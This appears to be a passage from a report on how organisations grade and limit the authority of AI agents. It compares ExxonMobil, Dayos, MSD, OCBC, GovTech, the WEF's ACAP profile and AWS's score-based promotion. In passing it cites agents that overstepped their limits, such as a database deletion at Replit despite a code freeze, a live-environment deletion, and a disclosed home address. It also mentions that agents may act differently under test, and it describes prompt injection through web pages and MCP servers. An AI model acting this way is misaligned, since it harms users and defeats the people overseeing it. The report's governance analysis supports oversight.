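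Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can check an agent's autonomy level. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company would certify the highest level at which the agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which argues with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. Adding a tool or changing the environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to reapply, with a quicker review for minor changes.

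Such a certificate could help ExxonMobil confirm that an agent with A3 permission does not behave like an A4 agent, but it would not show whether A3 is appropriate for a drilling database. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. An agent that can earn money alone has a different autonomy level from one that needs a simple approval first, but the risks are similar if the user readily approves.

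Feng and colleagues sketch a test for assigning autonomy levels in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses the required success rate, the user becomes more involved in each round until it passes. The agent's level depends on how much involvement it needed. But an agent can fail the first round because its developer designed it to wait for approval, or because it is not good enough at the task. The result mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate, unless the assessor also examines why the agent needed help.

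### Where the procedure relies on judgement

ExxonMobil's procedure depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", but Zheng and colleagues do not publish the questionnaire or the answers that led to A3 and A2. They say that the existing review process needs no fundamental revision and that other organisations can use their own risk assessments. This makes the method easy to adopt, but it also means that two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

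Publishing a scoring system would help, but assigning the scores would still require judgement. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and data sensitivity, and a single 3 puts it in the high-risk tier. They also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier, because any score above 1 already rules out low risk. One disputed score can therefore decide the tier. In their example, agents that handle purchases and payments score 1 for authority to act, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move these agents from medium to high risk.

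Zheng and colleagues also set no numerical threshold for moving an agent up a level, saying only that ExxonMobil may do so as its infrastructure matures and its confidence grows. *ARC*, by contrast, suggests at least 400 supervised hours for one kind of care-home robot, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, though it concedes that nobody has validated these figures. Zheng and colleagues expect to learn more about calibration as more applications go through the process. They want the levels to stay independent of changing technology, which is a good reason to leave benchmark scores out of the definitions but a weaker reason to omit a promotion threshold, since a count of supervised hours or rejected repairs would not go out of date with the next model.

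The most important omission may be a measure of agreement between reviewers. Zheng and colleagues want different teams to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they do not report whether teams do. Studies with comparable scales suggest consistency is difficult. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated the feasible level of human involvement in workplace tasks. Their agreement was 0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders rated how much work people had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level only half the time, though they never differed by more than one level.

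A difference of one level would matter a great deal at ExxonMobil, since the oilfield assistant can only advise at A2 but could act at A3. The company's trained advisers may agree more often than the raters in these studies, because they assess specific systems and have detailed project information.

That information could cause disagreement. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate, on an eight-level scale, how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the models were shown different evidence. Language models may not judge as ExxonMobil's advisers do, but the result is a reason to standardise the project file as well as the levels.

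Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. They clearly explain the reasoning behind each permission, but they don't report error rates or incidents, or compare the deployments with systems that went through the older process. They plan to study how reviewers' judgements vary across applications and publish the results. ExxonMobil could start by giving two teams of advisers the same project files and having each assign the levels without seeing the other's answers.

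## Dayos, MSD and OCBC: sorting tasks by risk

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for back-office work, sets permissions by task, whereas ExxonMobil gives one permission to a whole system. The same Dayos agent can act alone on one request and be barred from the next. Dayos describes this approach in version 1.5 of the framework that IMDA published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. The framework also includes accounts from the drug company MSD and the bank OCBC.

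The companies supplied these accounts themselves. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, asked for case studies of responsible deployment when the country launched the framework, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies are unlikely to answer such a request with failures, and none of the three accounts includes an error rate. The companies also defined their own risk classes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Singapore's framework lists types of harm, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches, but, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not set risk classes.

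### Dayos: three tiers of IT ticket

Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the commercial system it used to manage internal IT requests (tickets), with an agent built on its own platform, Hero. The replacement took 45 days, and Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licences. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in a tier, which determines how the agent works and what it may do.

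| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | The agent's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between programs | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
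| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | None |

When an employee forgets a password, the agent classes the ticket as tier 1 and proposes a reset. The employee confirms or objects until the ticket is closed, and no engineer takes part. The agent records a confidence score and its reasons for the classification, and a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these records biweekly. Dayos considers this review after the fact sufficient because every tier 1 action is reversible.

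The employee's confirmation shows that the agent did what the requester wanted, but not that the requester was entitled to it. An intruder posing as a colleague would also confirm a reset of that colleague's password. Dayos could change the password again, but it could not recover anything the intruder had copied in the meantime. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, the intruder could go unnoticed for that long, or longer if the sample misses the ticket. Dayos presumably checks identities before a reset, though it does not describe how.

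A tier 2 ticket might report that the payroll program has stopped receiving data from the personnel system. The agent checks the logs, queries both systems and identifies a probable cause, such as an expired credential. It then writes a summary and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer has to approve the fix before anything runs. The engineer's approval is a stronger check than the employee's confirmation, provided the engineer looks at the logs as well as the summary.

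If a developer asks to release a new version of the live billing service, the ticket is tier 3 and people handle it from start to finish. Under a similar rule at AWS, Kiro would probably not have been allowed to delete a live environment.

Dayos says it will reconsider tier 3 as safeguards improve and are proven in real environments. Its examples are multi-agent verification, in which agents check one another's work, and real-time anomaly detection. It would then consider limited automation of specific actions, which is safer than opening the whole tier. But Dayos gives no threshold and does not say who would judge the results, so this is more a statement of intent than a defined standard of evidence.

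It is also unclear how much the agent does alone. IMDA's case study says tier 1, which makes up 60% of all tickets, is fully automated. But in a June press release, Dayos (2026) says the agent resolves 60% of tier 1 tickets autonomously. Taken literally, that would be only 36% of all tickets. The press release may have misstated the earlier figure, but Dayos presents the figure as proof that Hero works, and sells Hero from $60,000 a year.

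### MSD: review routes for five levels of agency

MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols and to reduce documentation and quality review work. Its levels determine how closely the company examines an agent before approving it, unlike Dayos's tiers, which determine what an agent may do with a ticket.

MSD defines five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent can do, which data it uses and how people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, lightweight review, and those at the middle levels go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels also need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing "where appropriate".

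MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels of autonomy. It is building a runtime enforcement layer, software that checks an agent's actions against company policy as the agent runs, and will not enable higher levels until the layer is in place. This is similar to an evidence gate, except that the condition is that a control exists. MSD would also need evidence that the control works. It could test the layer as IMDA suggests in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, by attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold.

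Separate routes save reviewers' time for the agents that need it. They also give a team in a hurry a reason to describe its agent as less autonomous than it is, and MSD does not say who assigns the level. An agent approved by the quick route may later gain a tool or a new model, too. IMDA suggests sorting such changes by risk:

- Minor changes, such as refined prompts, get a lighter review.
- Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review.
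- Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

Classifying prompt changes as minor is questionable, because an agent's instructions affect its autonomy. A one-line change that replaces a fixed procedure with "use your judgement" belongs in the second group.

MSD has a simpler rule for the agents that vendors build into their software. By default, each can act only within the vendor's own products. The vendor will have tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that cross into other companies' systems. An agent in a personnel product might therefore update personnel records, and could damage them, but it could not change the payroll system. MSD can apply this rule without scoring an agent whose workings it cannot see.

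### OCBC: drafting without authority to decide

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, has to establish where a wealthy client's money came from. Its AI agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a source-of-wealth memo following the bank's guidelines. OCBC limits each agent to a narrow task such as extraction, drafting or checking. The agents have no authority to accept a client, grant credit or make a risk decision.

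People review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, so they can catch a misread figure before it reaches the memo. WealthBriefingAsia reports that the clients' relationship managers also review and refine each draft before it goes to the bank's compliance teams.

OCBC's descriptions of the agents' autonomy differ. The case study says the agents do not initiate actions and run only when a predefined workflow triggers them. On its website, OCBC says the tool "independently initiates and coordinates tasks" and prompts follow-up when information is missing. Both descriptions could be true if the bank's workflow opens the case and the agents then choose the steps within it. But a risk assessor who read only the website would probably rate the tool as more autonomous than one who read only the case study.

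According to Bank of Singapore (2025), writing a report now takes one hour instead of ten days. Staff used to spend some of that time learning about the client. In Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool*, a relationship manager says she used to spend days going through emails and documents, and now only has to verify the uploaded details and refine the draft. Like the engineers who use ExxonMobil's oilfield assistant, she may then know too little of the source material to notice an error or omission. OCBC could measure this by planting errors and omissions in some practice drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

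In July 2026, OCBC (2026) launched another platform, HELIOS. With HELIOS, most of the checks on a prospective customer are complete before the relationship manager speaks to them. The bank says it can open an account in 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks, while keeping its risk standards. Even if agents still make no decisions, a manager who has not yet spoken to the customer has less to check a draft against, which would be a good reason to reassess what the agents are permitted to do.

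### GovTech: from capabilities to controls

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, bases its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework on what an agent can do. The framework is unrelated to the two other schemes called ARC. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) list 13 capabilities, such as executing code, searching the internet and making business transactions. They assess capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same job, one tool can allow many different actions, and rules for each tool would soon be obsolete.

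An organisation applies the framework in five steps:

1. Developers declare the agent's capabilities, along with its components and design.
2. They look up the associated risks in a register. Each entry links a source of risk to a way of failing (the agent's own error, outside manipulation or a faulty tool) and to the resulting harm.
3. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in their own setting.
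4. They keep the risks that reach the organisation's threshold on both scores, and apply the controls that the register lists for them.
5. The organisation judges whether the residual risk is acceptable and adds further measures if it is not.

Khoo and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical agent called Vibe Coder, which lets people who cannot program build simple web applications. One of its seven capabilities is managing files and data, and one risk of this is that it overwrites or deletes a database. They score the impact at 3, because the agent releases applications only to a staging area for testing. They score the likelihood at 4, citing the deletion at Replit. Both scores meet the imagined company's threshold of 3, so the risk counts.

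The register lists three controls for this risk: keeping recoverable versions of stored data, withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it, and requiring a person's approval for destructive changes. Organisations must adopt the first but should "adopt or adapt" the other two, so a team could let the agent delete tables without approval, provided it can restore them. That is reasonable for test data, but the impact score depends on the staging area being separate from live data, and Lemkin wrongly assumed there was such a separation at Replit.

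In this example, 25 risks reach the threshold. A second hypothetical agent, which only researches topics on the web, has fewer capabilities and a higher threshold for likelihood. Ten of its 38 applicable risks remain, and they lead to 17 controls. The framework is partly meant to allow lighter treatment of simpler agents, but Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated it empirically.

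Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, yet granting someone access usually means changing that person's permissions. A reviewer who started from capabilities would notice this overlap, because GovTech's framework puts the handling of access controls under one capability, system management. Dayos may have meant routine requests in tier 1 and changes to the rules in tier 3, but the table in its case study does not make that distinction.

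### Who assigns the score

Dayos does not say who scored its tickets. It develops and sells the agent, so it had a commercial reason to find most tickets low-risk, although it would also suffer the consequences of mistakes in its own IT. Khoo and colleagues recommend that a central governance team validate and audit what developers declare. PwC Singapore divides the work further for a report-drafting system that IMDA also describes. The owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, and a separate team builds the system.

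A second team can correct for self-interest, but honest reviewers may still disagree. In the web-research example, Khoo and colleagues score the impact of being unable to audit failures as 1 in one place and 2 in another. This may be an editing slip, and neither score reaches the threshold. For Vibe Coder, though, a reviewer who considered test data disposable might lower the impact of the deletion risk by one point, to 2. That would put it below the threshold, and the framework would no longer require any of the three controls for that risk.

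At Dayos, people assigned the ticket types to tiers in advance, but the agent classifies each incoming ticket, so its own classification determines what it may do. The requester writes the ticket and can describe a sensitive change as a routine access request. In a May press release, Dayos (2026) says that access controls on the tools block unauthorised actions whatever the agent's reasoning. These controls would limit the damage from a misclassified ticket only if the tool for routine requests cannot also grant sensitive access. A tool that could add people only to a fixed list of low-risk folders would meet this condition.

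### When low-risk actions add up

Suppose the intruder with the reset password uses the colleague's account to request access to a folder of customer records, then copies the records. Dayos would class both the password reset and the access request as tier 1. An administrator can reverse the reset and remove the access, but that would not undo the theft.

Sequences can also go wrong without an attacker. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much stock or too little. Small error rates also accumulate. If each of ten steps is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence is correct only about 90% of the time.

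*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in which Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for the buyer to go there, without the seller's knowledge. Answering a buyer's question and arranging a collection are ordinary parts of a sale, and a team scoring them separately might well have put both in its lowest tier. The gym agent that removed another customer from a waiting list also had an apparently low-risk task, and a score for "book a class" would not have covered the removal.

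Organisations can reduce the problem by scoring whole workflows as well as single tasks. IMDA recommends taint tracing (mapping how untrusted data could move through a system) and testing agents individually and together. Dayos could make a ticket's tier depend on recent events, so that an access request soon after a password reset goes to an engineer. MSD confines vendors' agents, which also helps because it prevents a sequence of tasks from running across several companies' products.

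GovTech's framework deals with sequences less directly. Khoo and colleagues recognise that capabilities can interact to create a new risk, but they treat this as part of the residual risk and score risks one at a time in their register. Reviewers therefore have to notice risky combinations themselves. For example, an agent that can search the web, read internal files and send official messages might follow an instruction planted on a web page and send a confidential file to an outsider.

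### Where the evidence comes from

After an organisation assigns a task to a tier, someone still has to test whether the agent can do it safely. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends setting the extent of testing and the pass thresholds according to the system's risks.

In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for this work, with four steps: identifying the risks, designing realistic tests, analysing the logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that testers using the kit should examine an agent's entire course of action, including its reasoning, as well as the final output. The gym agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a booking.

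One of IMDA's case studies shows what such evidence can look like. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent that answers business questions for staff at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, to see whether it might reveal information that a user had no right to see. The tests used seven user accounts and covered four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several turns, for instance by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Dayos could test access requests similarly by having staff ask for access they should not get.

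Knovel is also one of the first five companies that Singapore has accredited to test AI systems. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific competencies, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so customers still have to check that a tester is qualified for the job.

Dayos's tiers produce different amounts of evidence. Audits of tier 1 show how often the agent makes mistakes on routine tickets. In tier 2, engineers accept, correct or reject each fix the agent proposes, and a long record of accepted fixes of one kind could support moving that kind to tier 1. Tier 3 produces no such record, because the agent never works on those tickets. To gather evidence for reopening tier 3, Dayos could have the agent write a plan for each release while engineers do the real work without seeing the plan. The engineers could then run the agent's plan on a copy of the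 live system and record what breaks.

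## The World Economic Forum's authorization profile: writing the decision down

The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) is a form on which a company like Dayos would have to record who scored its tickets and what evidence would reopen its highest tier. The World Economic Forum published it with the consultancy Capgemini in May 2026, drawing on workshops and interviews with the Forum's working group on safe AI systems.

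A profile covers one deployment of an agent in one workflow. A company that uses the same agent for customer refunds and supplier invoices needs two profiles because the risks differ. Several agents that work together count as one system and share a profile. An agent that an employee builds as a personal experiment doesn't need a profile until it interacts with company systems, operates across teams or does something consequential. This exemption probably covers few agents, since an agent with no connection to company systems is of limited use at work.

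### The seven sections

Each section of the profile has a completion test. Sections D and E have two, one for the design and one for release. The "promotion gates" in section E require evidence before an agent's authority is increased.

| Section | What it records | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose and limits | Approvers have accepted the purpose, the limits, the triggers for escalation and a named deployment owner |
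| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | The deployment owner has accepted the description, including whether the agent deals with other organisations |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, and a register of events with significant effects | Every action has a category, every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver, and section E lists the requirements for more authority |
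| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | Design: every limit has a technical control. Release: the controls work in the live system, normal operation cannot bypass them, and staff have tested how to stop the agent |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests for release and for any later increase in authority | Design: the team has justified a risk tier and worked out the assurance it requires. Release: the agent has met the thresholds for that tier |
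| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Alerts, incidents and every material change | Monitoring is live, staff have practised escalation, and the log describes the version going into use |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and the events that trigger an earlier review | The required people have approved the release and set the schedule and triggers |

Section D has the most useful test, because someone can check it by trying to break a rule. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit would have gone into section C as a prohibition. Section D would then have stayed incomplete, because nothing in the product could enforce the freeze. Having a second AI model monitor the first would not have been enough either, since under ACAP, AI oversight cannot be the only safeguard for a critical limit. The tests for sections A and B are weaker. These sections are complete once the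 responsible people approve the wording, so a vague description can pass if nobody objects.

Section C covers consequential events, which are any outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical, reputational or customer-facing effect. A strict reading could include every email to a customer. The World Economic Forum lets software act as the checkpoint, for example by rejecting any payment above a limit, so staff can focus on the most important events.

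### How the risk tier determines the evidence

The team describes the agent's role and technical design before assigning a risk tier, because the same model is more dangerous with a payment tool than without one. The tier limits how much authority the agent can have at the start. It also determines the assurance level, which is how confident the organisation must be that the agent will stay within its limits. The assurance level determines which tests the agent must pass, and what results it needs, for release and for promotion.

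A mistake in the risk tier therefore affects every later step. If the invented shop rated its refund agent low-risk, it might let the agent pay small refunds alone after checking 50 sample refunds. A medium rating might require the 299 correct proposals and the test with planted instructions, and a high rating might require an outside tester as well.

Teams should also consider what their agents have in common. If ten agents use the same model, one flaw in it could affect all ten, and a tier based on each agent's own losses would not reflect this shared risk. The evidence also has to cover usefulness, such as accuracy compared with human staff, time saved and running cost, because an agent that saves no time is not worth even a small risk, even if it makes no mistakes.

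ACAP sets no numerical thresholds and does not define the tiers or assurance levels. The same thresholds would be hard to justify across such different deployments, and they are easier to set for a single use, as Utah has done for an AI that prescribes medicine. But without them, two companies could complete the form properly and treat the same agent very differently, as with ExxonMobil's procedure. The form does require a team to commit to a threshold before it sees the results, and a reviewer can then ask why the team chose 299 proposals instead of 30.

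No organisation appears to have said publicly that it uses ACAP. The World Economic Forum names no adopters, although employees of Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and OpenAI contributed to the playbook. Shajari cites the profile, but only as related research. Completed profiles would be internal documents, so some companies may be using them without saying so. However, the benefits the Forum lists, such as faster deployment with less risk, are still predictions.

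### A profile for the refund agent

A short profile for the shop's agent might look like this, with invented details throughout.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| A | Answers emails about orders and proposes refunds. Passes legal threats and injury claims to a person. Deployment owner: head of customer service |
| B | Uses the order database and payment system. Handles names, addresses and purchase histories. US customers only |
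| C | Permitted: reading the writer's orders, drafting replies. Conditional: refunds up to $50 with a staff member's approval, larger refunds with a supervisor's. Prohibited: closing accounts |
| D | The refund tool rejects requests without approval from a staff account and stops at $1,000 a day. The agent has no tool for sending email or closing accounts. The duty manager can cut off its access |
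| E | Medium risk. For release: matches the correct decision on 95 of 100 past requests and obeys none of 40 emails with planted instructions. To pay small refunds alone: 299 correct proposals in a row and a new attack test |
| F | Baseline: version 1, with its model, instructions and tools. Alert: three refunds in a day to accounts less than a month old |
| G | Signed by the head of customer service and the finance director. Review every three months, or immediately after a new model, a new refund policy or an alert |

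The head of customer service leads the first phase, design and assessment. Developers describe what the agent can do and where it is known to fail. Experienced refund staff supply difficult cases, such as a customer who returned half an order, and risk and compliance staff review the draft. At the first gate, the deployment owner and the accountable risk owner, here the finance director, must both approve the draft. The agent still has no access to real orders.

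During preparation and release, engineers build the controls and run the agent on a copy of the shop's systems where no money can move. The tests should include missing information, broken tools and attacks. An agent may behave differently when it is being tested, which is one reason to keep monitoring it afterwards. Staff also practise cutting off its access. The second gate requires test results that meet the thresholds, working monitoring, and signatures from both owners and, if the tier requires it, from security or compliance staff. If the agent matches the correct decision on only 91 of the 100 past requests, the team delays the release and returns to an earlier step.

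The agent then goes live, with a person approving every refund, and the monitoring phase begins. This phase's gate is a set of conditions the shop must meet for as long as the agent runs. Staff must be able to reconstruct any refund from start to finish, including what the agent read and who approved the payment. They must also investigate incidents, record near misses and hold the reviews on time. The 299 proposals accumulate during this phase.

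The deployment owner answers for what the agent does in the workflow. The risk owner accepts the residual risk and approves any later increase in authority. A third person, the on-call operations owner, supervises the live agent and can intervene. In the original example, the head of customer service alone would have signed off on automatic refunds. A second signature helps because the head of customer service benefits from faster refunds, while the finance director has to explain the losses.

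ACAP does not expressly require the risk owner to be independent of the deployment owner. If a shop's head of customer service owns the deployment, the shop could appoint that person's deputy as risk owner and still complete section G. The World Economic Forum does tell organisations to decide in advance who settles disagreements between the operations owner and the risk owner.

### Changing an approved agent

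The test results in section E come from one version of the system, so if the shop changes the model after 250 correct proposals, the count should start again. In Shajari's terms, the 250 results would still be valid, because the old version did make those proposals correctly, but they would no longer be applicable to the agent in use.

ACAP's appendix requires re-authorisation in these cases:

- The scope, context, tools or authority change.
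- An incident occurs.
- Monitoring detects drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour.
- The risk tier changes. The risk owner has to reconsider the tier after an incident, drift, a new tool, a new jurisdiction or a material change of scope.

Scheduled reviews continue even if none of these things happens.

The list does not mention a new model. Elsewhere, the World Economic Forum lists a change of model as a possible improvement and requires re-authorisation if an improvement affects the agent's "practical mandate". A team in a hurry could argue that a new model with the same tools and limits does not affect that mandate, so the sample profile names a new model as a trigger. The automatic demotion that *Soei* proposes for coding agents would also cover a model upgrade if the upgrade pushed the agent's test results past a threshold.

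Giving an agent more authority requires new evidence and new signatures. Even after the agent has made 299 correct proposals and passed an attack test, staff keep approving small refunds until both owners have signed. The new version of the profile must then show which sections changed and why. The organisation also records an agent's retirement, including who takes over its tasks and when it lost access.

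A profile can become inaccurate if, for example, an engineer raises the daily cap during a busy week and forgets to update section D. The Forum wants profiles to eventually be machine-readable and enforceable by software, so that the approved limit and the actual limit are the same entry. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that run on agents, already does this for autonomy levels. It stores each level in a version-controlled file that agents cannot edit, so every change is recorded.

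When one agent calls another, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. Suppose the shop adds a delivery-tracking agent that can read orders but can't propose refunds. If it calls the refund agent, the refund agent can read orders for it but can't propose a refund. An attacker who takes over the tracking agent therefore can't use it to reach the payment system.

However, the rule gives designers a reason to grant a coordinating agent broad access, because the agent needs every permission that its helpers will use on its behalf. This conflicts with least privilege. An agent that holds a permission may also be a poor judge of who else should use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate "meta-permissions" that control which permissions an agent may pass on. The coordinator could then hold the refund permission but pass it only to the refund agent.

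### What suppliers disclose

Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's characteristics, training data, test results and known limitations. System cards explain how a model fits into a larger application and assess the risks. Agent cards list an agent's components, tools, memory and intended behaviour. The shop could learn from these that its agent can issue refunds and how often the model obeyed planted instructions in tests. They would not show whether the agent may issue a $40 refund without approval, because that is the shop's decision and belongs in its profile.

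The shop still needs the supplier's documents to complete the profile, and often they don't exist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates, using information available up to 31 December 2025. Only four had system cards specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the number depends on what qualifies. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23.

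Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four, according to the AI Agent Index website. Business agents had the largest gaps in documentation. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent. They found nothing for 66% of these items on business agents, compared with 44% on chat agents.

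These figures measure what developers publish. A supplier may test its agent thoroughly and share the results only with customers, and Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The sample also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and narrow products such as legal assistants. Section E will therefore often depend on the buyer's own tests, or on results the supplier has to provide as a condition of sale.

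### Promotion by score at AWS

Under ACAP, an agent gets more authority only after people sign for it. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which software makes that decision and gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing.

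| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | None | Read and list data |
| T2 | 41–70 | 46 | Also write data, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| T4 | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

To move up, an agent must stay above the next tier's entry score for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its tier, its safety score drops below a separate minimum, or the software detects a prompt injection. The five-point gap between the bottom of a tier and its entry score keeps an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. A gateway outside the agent's program enforces the tier, so the agent cannot ignore it.

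The best argument for this design is speed. If an agent starts making mistakes at night, it loses access before people can meet to discuss it. The software also applies the same standard to every agent, even when a team has a deadline. The design is stricter than ACAP about changes. Any change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests, and one unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the release.

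AWS reports no results for its design, but a similar one has run in production. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The system promotes and demotes agents separately for each type of fault, based on measures such as success rate and how often people override them. The agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults alone. They act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those affected customers. This shows that automatic promotion can work for familiar, reversible repairs. Malik does not publish the thresholds or compare the system with one where people approve each promotion.

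Fifty actions are a small sample. An agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing 50 actions without one. The actions may also differ from those the agent is then allowed to take. The shop's agent could raise its score by looking up orders and then gain the authority to pay refunds.

An average can also hide serious problems. If people reject 30% of an agent's proposals, AWS caps the agent's safety score at 70, but its total could still reach 94 with perfect marks for everything else. That is more than enough to move from T2 to T3, where people review only anomalies. The separate safety minimum would prevent this if it were above 70, but AWS does not specify a value.

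A person who approves a promotion can ask whether the agent's past work resembles what it will now do alone. The finance director might know that fraud rises before Christmas and delay the change until January. If the decision turns out badly, somebody has to explain it. Fixed rules can capture some of this judgement. *The Agentic Company OS* assigns trust to each skill separately and requires approval for refunds above a threshold, however well the agent performs. AWS's gateway could apply a similar rule, because it checks the details of each request.

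A risk owner with 200 profiles to review may sign most of them after a glance at the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, based on a reputation score or safety certificate. This seems reasonable if the organisation has checked that the tasks really are reversible.

The most sensible arrangement for the refund agent is probably to let software reduce its authority but require a person to increase it. A mistaken demotion means staff must approve refunds for a while, whereas a mistaken promotion can cost money before anyone notices. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose this combination in *The Digital Apprentice*. In their design, an agent becomes eligible for promotion in a particular skill when the rate at which people correct it has fallen and is low, but a person must also authorise the change. Demotion is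 automatic, and the agent needs a new authorisation to regain its position. ACAP is compatible with this, since it calls for immediate containment when monitoring finds certain warning signs, such as an agent accumulating credentials.

A rule for automatic demotion needs to catch gradual declines as well as sudden ones. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that lowers an agent's authority only after a sharp drop in its score. Over a 20-step period of decline, the agent had too much authority for an average of 0.8 time steps when the decline was sudden, and for 16 to 19 when the same decline was gradual. AWS's fixed boundaries would eventually catch a gradual decline, but an agent in T3 could fall from a score of 90 to 72 without losing any permissions.

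## Singapore's GovTech: releasing coding agents in phases

AWS's design gives an agent more authority as its score rises. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), whose risk framework starts from an agent's capabilities, instead gave its coding agents narrow permissions at first and widened them in phases. IMDA published GovTech's account as a case study.

In October 2025, GovTech gave its staff two agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. It added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. The agency had already studied an older form of Copilot, which *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) describes as offering suggestions and completions while a developer works.

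### Three limits in phase one

GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks, including manipulation of the agent, hallucination (where a model makes something up) and the takeover of servers that connect agents to outside tools. It then built technical controls against them. Chang Sau Sheong, the agency's chief technology officer, writes in *From vibe coding to agentic engineering* (2026) that Copilot, Windsurf and another assistant, GitLab Duo, first ran in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what software can affect. GovTech does not say whether it repeated the tests for Claude Code, which arrived six months later.

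The first phase had three limits:

- **Users:** only GovTech employees could use the agents, because a smaller group in one organisation is easier to train than the whole government.
- **Tools:** the agents could use their built-in functions but could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
- **Systems:** the agents could work only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data.

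MCP is a standard way for an AI system to connect to other software. With MCP, an agent building a web page can read a drawing directly from Figma, a design program, as the Singapore Government Design System's *What is MCP?* explains. Without it, the developer would have to describe the drawing in words. The agent connects to a program called an MCP server. If an attacker controls that server, anything it returns to the agent can contain planted instructions. Some servers also let the agent change things in the connected system.

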